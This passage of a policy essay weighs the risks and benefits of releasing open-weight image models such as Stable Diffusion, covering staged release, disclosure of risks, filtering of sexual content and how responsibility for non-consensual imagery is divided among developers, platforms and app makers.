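Here *p* is the chance that the delay will lead the developer to prevent some harm, *H* is the size of that harm, and *B* is the benefit people lose by waiting. Suppose a fault would lead to 100 abusive images a month. If the developer could find and fix it on a hosted service within a month, *H* is 100 images. If people keep using faulty downloaded copies for three years, *H* is 3,600. If *p* and *B* are the same for both models, the argument for delay is 36 times stronger for the downloadable one.

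The value of *p* depends on what the developer is willing to do with the results. If it intends to publish the model whatever the tests find, and can't fix the problems they reveal, *p* is close to zero and the delay achieves nothing. Laboratory tests suggest that people can undo many safeguards in image models with fairly few resources, so a developer that takes irreversibility seriously must sometimes be prepared not to release the weights.

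The benefits lost by waiting could be substantial. Brooks argued that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood" to check performance and find faults, whereas with closed models they have to trust the developer. He also told senators that people could build new products on open models without spending tens of millions of dollars on research and computing. Hospitals, banks and public agencies could avoid depending on a handful of suppliers. In its earlier submission to the Senate, Stability AI compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs a significant share of the world's web servers.

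Kapoor and colleagues broadly agree about these benefits, but they note that some kinds of research require the training data as well as the weights. In the case of Stable Diffusion, for example, researchers found CSAM in LAION's collection by examining the dataset, which LAION had made public. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented.

Most of these benefits don't require a model that can easily make sexual images. A hospital or a bank would lose nothing if the developer filtered out pornography, provided the filter didn't damage other images. Kamachee and colleagues think developers could greatly reduce NCII without keeping powerful models closed, and they don't argue that open-weight models do more harm than good. One of them, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, also co-wrote the paper on marginal risk.

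### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can gain some experience before an irreversible step by releasing a model in stages. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, describes six levels of access:

- fully closed
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access through a simple interface
- access through a cloud service or programming interface
- downloadable weights
- fully open, with the training data and other components

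Kamachee and colleagues cite this framework when they recommend staged release. The best-known early example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In 2019 the company released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. According to Kapoor and colleagues, OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that time and then released the largest version.

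Stability AI began Stable Diffusion with hosted access too, but Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman writes that substantial research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so the testing period would probably have been too short even without the leak. The leak also shows that sharing weights with selected researchers isn't a dependable intermediate step. Meta had the same problem in March 2023, when someone leaked a language model offered only to approved researchers. A developer has more control if it keeps the weights on its own servers until it is ready to publish them.

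Staged release can reveal careless misuse and unexpected techniques, but it can miss people planning abuse, who may avoid a service that records their prompts and wait until they can download the model. Finding little misuse during a trial therefore doesn't show that a public release will be safe.

The developer also has to pay for servers, secure the weights, and employ people to study what users do. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder for academics and small developers than for large companies. Brooks objected similarly to mandatory audits, notices and licences, saying they would disproportionately burden people who share or contribute to open models.

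This is a good reason not to require the same process of everyone. A student who publishes a slightly modified landscape model adds little risk, and requiring her to run a monitored service for three months would probably just stop her from publishing. It is a poor excuse for Stability AI, which could afford to train the model and already had a hosted trial running. A hosting platform or public research centre could run the trial for small developers with unusually capable models.

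### Whether disclosure passes responsibility on

Kapoor and colleagues note that open models have no established division of responsibility for safety between developer and user. They recommend that developers disclose which precautions they have taken and which they are leaving to others. Brooks told senators that Stability AI published known risks and limitations to help downstream companies "decide on additional mitigations".

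Shifting some responsibility through a warning can work well between businesses. If a developer warns a bank that its model invents facts, the bank can test it, add checks or choose another. If the bank ignores the warning and loses money, it is partly to blame. Similarly, a patient who agrees to surgery takes on some of its risk. In both cases, the party warned can act on the warning and suffers at least some of the harm if things go wrong.

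Sexual abuse imagery doesn't fit this pattern, as the table shows. The answers are rough judgements that draw on the interviews with people who modify and document models.

| Person or company | Reads the warning? | Can act on it? | Bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank using a model internally | Probably | Yes, by testing it and adding checks | Partly |
| The maker of an ordinary image app | Probably | Yes, by filtering prompts and images | Only through complaints, lawsuits or lost business |
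| A hobbyist who shares adapters | Sometimes | Partly, but may know little about the original model | Rarely |
| Someone who wants to make NCII | Perhaps | Yes, but doesn't want to | No |
| The person depicted | Almost never | No | Yes |

A warning helps people avoid accidents, but an abuser doesn't make NCII by accident, and the person depicted never agreed to the risk.

Brooks drew a related distinction between reliability and misuse. He treated the reliability of a finished product as a conventional safety problem, which openness helps to solve because companies can inspect and adjust the model, but he acknowledged that open models pose "unique challenges" in preventing misuse. The argument from disclosure is much more convincing for reliability than for misuse.

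An app maker who ignores what the developer disclosed can also be responsible, but the developer remains responsible for steps that only it could have taken, such as filtering the original training data.

### Lawful sexual images

Some people object that developers who filter out sexual material also prevent adults from making lawful art and pornography. Mink and colleagues interviewed people who made both.

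FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, argues against new restrictions on AI-generated images. American law presumes that speech is protected unless it falls into a recognised exception, such as defamation or true threats. FIRE points out that people could already make defamatory images with Photoshop and victims could sue. In its view, AI changes only "the level of effort required".

That is a fair point about whether a given image should be legal, since a fake doesn't become worse because it was easy to make. But effort greatly affects the number of victims. Few teenagers will put ten hours of skilled work into a fake image of a classmate, but many more might make one if it takes two minutes. Being able to sue afterwards also doesn't help a victim who can't identify the person responsible.

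The constitutional argument applies to governments, which American law prevents from restricting most speech. A company can decide not to train its own model on pornography without breaking that rule, just as a publisher can decide not to print erotica. A law requiring every developer to filter would raise a more serious constitutional question. Kamachee and colleagues note that consensual nudification is probably protected speech in some places.

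A filter can't separate lawful images from unlawful ones, because depicting a consenting adult requires the same abilities as producing NCII, or very similar ones. Solaiman adds that filters may fail to tell sexual content from other nudity, and that blocking sensitive topics can exclude whole groups of people. When Stability AI filtered version 2, it also made ordinary pictures of people worse. According to Fortune, Mostaque told users that the company had to choose which kinds of images to stop people from generating.

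Filtering does burden lawful users, but the burden is limited because they can fine-tune a filtered model on pictures of consenting adults, or download one that somebody else has trained this way. Abusers can get around the filter by the same method. It would be inconsistent to argue both that filtering is useless because anyone can reverse it and that it puts an end to lawful erotic art. Some artists would have to do extra work or wait for someone else to do it, which seems reasonable if filtering also deters a substantial number of casual abusers.

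A developer could instead train a separate model for adult content on images whose subjects had agreed to that use. This would respect the people in the training data but wouldn't protect anyone else, since users could still add an adapter trained on images of someone who hadn't agreed.

### Dividing responsibility along the chain

Brooks asked Congress to rely on ordinary product liability for AI instead of creating new liability rules, and to take account of what each company in the chain does. Kapoor and colleagues warn that rules that hold developers responsible for everything people later do with open models would be very hard or impossible to follow. Both points are reasonable, but a developer is still responsible for taking the precautions it can before release.

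It makes sense to expect each party to do what it is best placed to do. Dataset makers can remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before anyone trains on it. LAION introduced the dataset behind Stable Diffusion in March 2022. Researchers reported CSAM in it in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had used the original for more than two years, and the cleaned version couldn't change the models they had already trained. A developer that uses someone else's dataset should therefore check it too.

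Kamachee and colleagues argue that hosting platforms add to the harm if they don't actively look for models made for NCII. In May 2026 they searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with such models and found more than 29,000 results. Many of these may be harmless, since a suggestive word in a name doesn't show what a model is for, but the results give moderators a place to start. Kamachee and colleagues also cite a 404 Media report that some banned models of real people remained on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

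App makers have the most direct control over what their customers can do. A company that sells an "undressing" service can't reasonably blame the model's developer for a feature it chose to offer. The developer may still deserve some blame for making that feature easy to build.

When several parties share responsibility, each may assume that another will act. Kapoor and colleagues point out that reducing non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) requires developers to coordinate with platforms such as Civitai and with social media companies, and that assessing the risk won't by itself bring about this coordination. Before publishing its weights, a developer could agree with the main hosting platforms on who will check new derivatives for NCII, how victims can report them, and how quickly the platforms will take them down.
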